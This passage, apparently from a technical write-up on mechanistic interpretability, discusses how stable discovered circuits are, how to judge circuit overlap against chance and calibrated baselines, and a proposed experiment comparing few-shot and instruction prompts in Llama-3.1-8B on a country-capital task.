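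The circuit that a search finds also depends on the sample of prompts and the search settings. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated circuit searches on 100 random resamples of the same prompts. Across three models and three tasks, the circuits had an average edge overlap of 0.56, compared with 0.80 when the prompts were reworded. Sampling noise can therefore change a circuit more than rewording does.

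In one case, two searches combined scores across prompts differently and used different replacement values. They found circuits with 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086. But the circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of the prompts.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. That would take a lot of computation for few-shot prompts in a large model. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend only three or more searches, or at least five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping only the edges found in most of them. Repeating the searches for each prompt style also shows how much the circuit varies within a style, which is needed to compare the styles.

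### Overlap and chance

Suppose that one circuit contains $k_1$ of a model's $N$ components and another contains $k_2$. If the circuits are unrelated, each component of the first has a chance of $k_2/N$ of being in the second. The expected number in common is

$$\frac{k_1 k_2}{N}$$

Two random sets of 20 heads out of 1,024 share $20 \times 20 / 1{,}024 \approx 0.39$ heads on average. Davidson and colleagues found four shared heads in Llama-3.1-8B, about ten times as many. The probability that two random sets would share at least four is less than one in a thousand.

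The two CodeLlama circuits of Bhaskar and colleagues have 1,041 and 1,464 edges out of 3,872,820. The chance value happens to be about 0.39 again, and the circuits actually share 653 edges. Several figures can describe this overlap, and some of them couldn't reach 100% with circuits of such unequal size:

| Measure | Value | Highest value possible |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the smaller circuit | 62.7% | 100% |
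| Share of the larger circuit | 44.6% | 71% |
| Share of all edges in either circuit | 35% | 71% |
| Multiple of the chance value | About 1,660 | About 2,650 |

The paper puts the edge overlap at over 1,700 times the chance value, slightly more than the 1,660 its edge counts imply. The difference matters little because the multiple mostly reflects the size of the graph. Even two identical sets of 20 heads would share only 51 times the chance value. The multiples of 1,660 for edges and 10 for heads therefore aren't comparable, and they don't show that CodeLlama's circuits are 166 times as similar.

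Random selection is also too easy a baseline, so it is more informative to place the overlap between two extremes. The lower one is the overlap with a circuit for an unrelated task in the same format, and the upper one is the overlap between repeated searches within one prompt style:

$$s = \frac{O_{\text{between styles}} - O_{\text{unrelated task}}}{O_{\text{within style}} - O_{\text{unrelated task}}}$$

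If the overlap is 0.35 between styles, 0.10 with an unrelated task and 0.60 within a style, $s$ is 0.5. If the overlap with the unrelated task were 0.30 instead, $s$ would fall to 0.17. If it stayed at 0.10 but the overlap within a style were 0.40, $s$ would rise to 0.83. The values for the unrelated task and within a style are invented, because the CodeLlama study measured neither. An overlap of 0.35 between styles could therefore mean that the circuits are almost as similar as they could be, or hardly more similar than circuits for different tasks.

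The formula is inferred from earlier problems with overlap, and it requires circuits of equal size. For lists of heads, it also helps to report the overlap at several cut-offs and the correlation between the effects of all heads.

### A design for countries and capitals

In an experiment on naming capitals, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would be a sensible model for studying attention heads, since both Davidson et al. and Yang et al. used it. Finding the edge circuits may require a smaller model.

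1. Write the four prompts with four examples each, along with the control prefixes. Prepare five wordings of the instruction and five sets of examples.
2. Keep the countries for which the model answers correctly with the instruction, with the examples and with both, including the versions about another country and about currencies.
3. Patch every head at the query and at the final colon, once with the country changed and once with the task changed. Record the effects in logits.
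4. Extract circuits of one fixed size, five times for each of the three successful prompts and each of the two corruptions. Do the same for an unrelated task, such as antonyms.
5. Run each circuit on the other prompt style, keeping only its own edges. Use random circuits and the antonym circuits as controls.
6. Exchange activations between the two styles, as described below.
7. Remove the most important few-shot heads while the model successfully follows the instruction, and the reverse. Compare the damage with that from random heads in the same layers.

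The fourth step requires 30 circuit searches for capitals alone. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed 13.9 hours to find one circuit in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. At that rate, running the searches one after another would take about 17 days. Longer few-shot prompts would increase that time.

The controls in the fifth step should score near zero. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ran random circuits on a verb agreement task, accuracy was at most 0.4%. Circuits for copying reached at most 7.1% on the same task in four of the models, but up to 17.3% in the smallest. If antonym circuits did well on the capitals task, the test would be too lenient to show anything about the effect of examples.

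The same paper provides a precedent for exchanging activations. Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from another copying prompt and checked whether the model then gave the other prompt's answer. The largest model did so about 97% of the time, whether or not the inserted activation came from a prompt with equally common words. However, this result comes from layer 21 of 24, where the residual stream may already contain the answer. If it does, the swap would work even if different mechanisms had produced the two prompts' answers.

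A better exchange uses earlier layers or individual heads, and a donor whose answer differs in both country and task. Suppose the donor is a few-shot prompt about Japan's currency, and the recipient is an instruction prompt about Egypt's capital. The new answer then shows what the inserted activations carried:

| Answer after the exchange | What moved from the few-shot run |
|---|---|
| Cairo | Nothing that the later layers used |
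| pound | The task |
| Tokyo | The country |
| yen | Both, or the finished answer |

An output of "pound" would be strong evidence that the instruction run can use a task signal from examples, because "pound" is not the answer to either prompt. The same exchange between two instruction prompts shows how often it works when both prompts have the same style. Nobody seems to have tried this four-way test on few-shot and instruction prompts.

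Researchers should decide in advance what will count as success. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this when testing their method on transformers trained to follow two rules. They required that the edges specific to one rule be less than half as useful for the other, and that repeated circuits for the same rule keep at least 80% of their accuracy on one another's prompts.

If overlap and the functional tests point in different directions, the functional tests should count for more.

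The table lists the patterns of results that would support each conclusion. The individual tests come from published studies, but the combinations are inferred, and no study has checked them against models with known mechanisms. The patterns apply to each corruption separately, because a model could execute the task the same way under both prompt styles but identify it differently.

| Conclusion | Overlap | Each circuit run on the other style | Exchange of activations | Effect sizes |
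|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mechanism | Usually close to that within a style | Works about as well as on its own style | Works as often as within a style | Similar for each component |
| Amplified mechanism | High over the full ranking, though short lists may differ | Works both ways, perhaps with a smaller margin in one style | Works both ways, but activations from the weaker style have less effect | Larger in one style by roughly the same factor throughout |
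| Partly shared mechanism | Between that within a style and that with an unrelated task | Keeps part of the performance, or works in only one direction | Works for some stages, such as the country but not the task | Similar for some components, near zero in one style for others |
| Separate mechanisms | Close to that with an unrelated task | Fails both ways | Works no better than with activations from an unrelated task | Large in one style and near zero in the other, with little damage across styles after removal |
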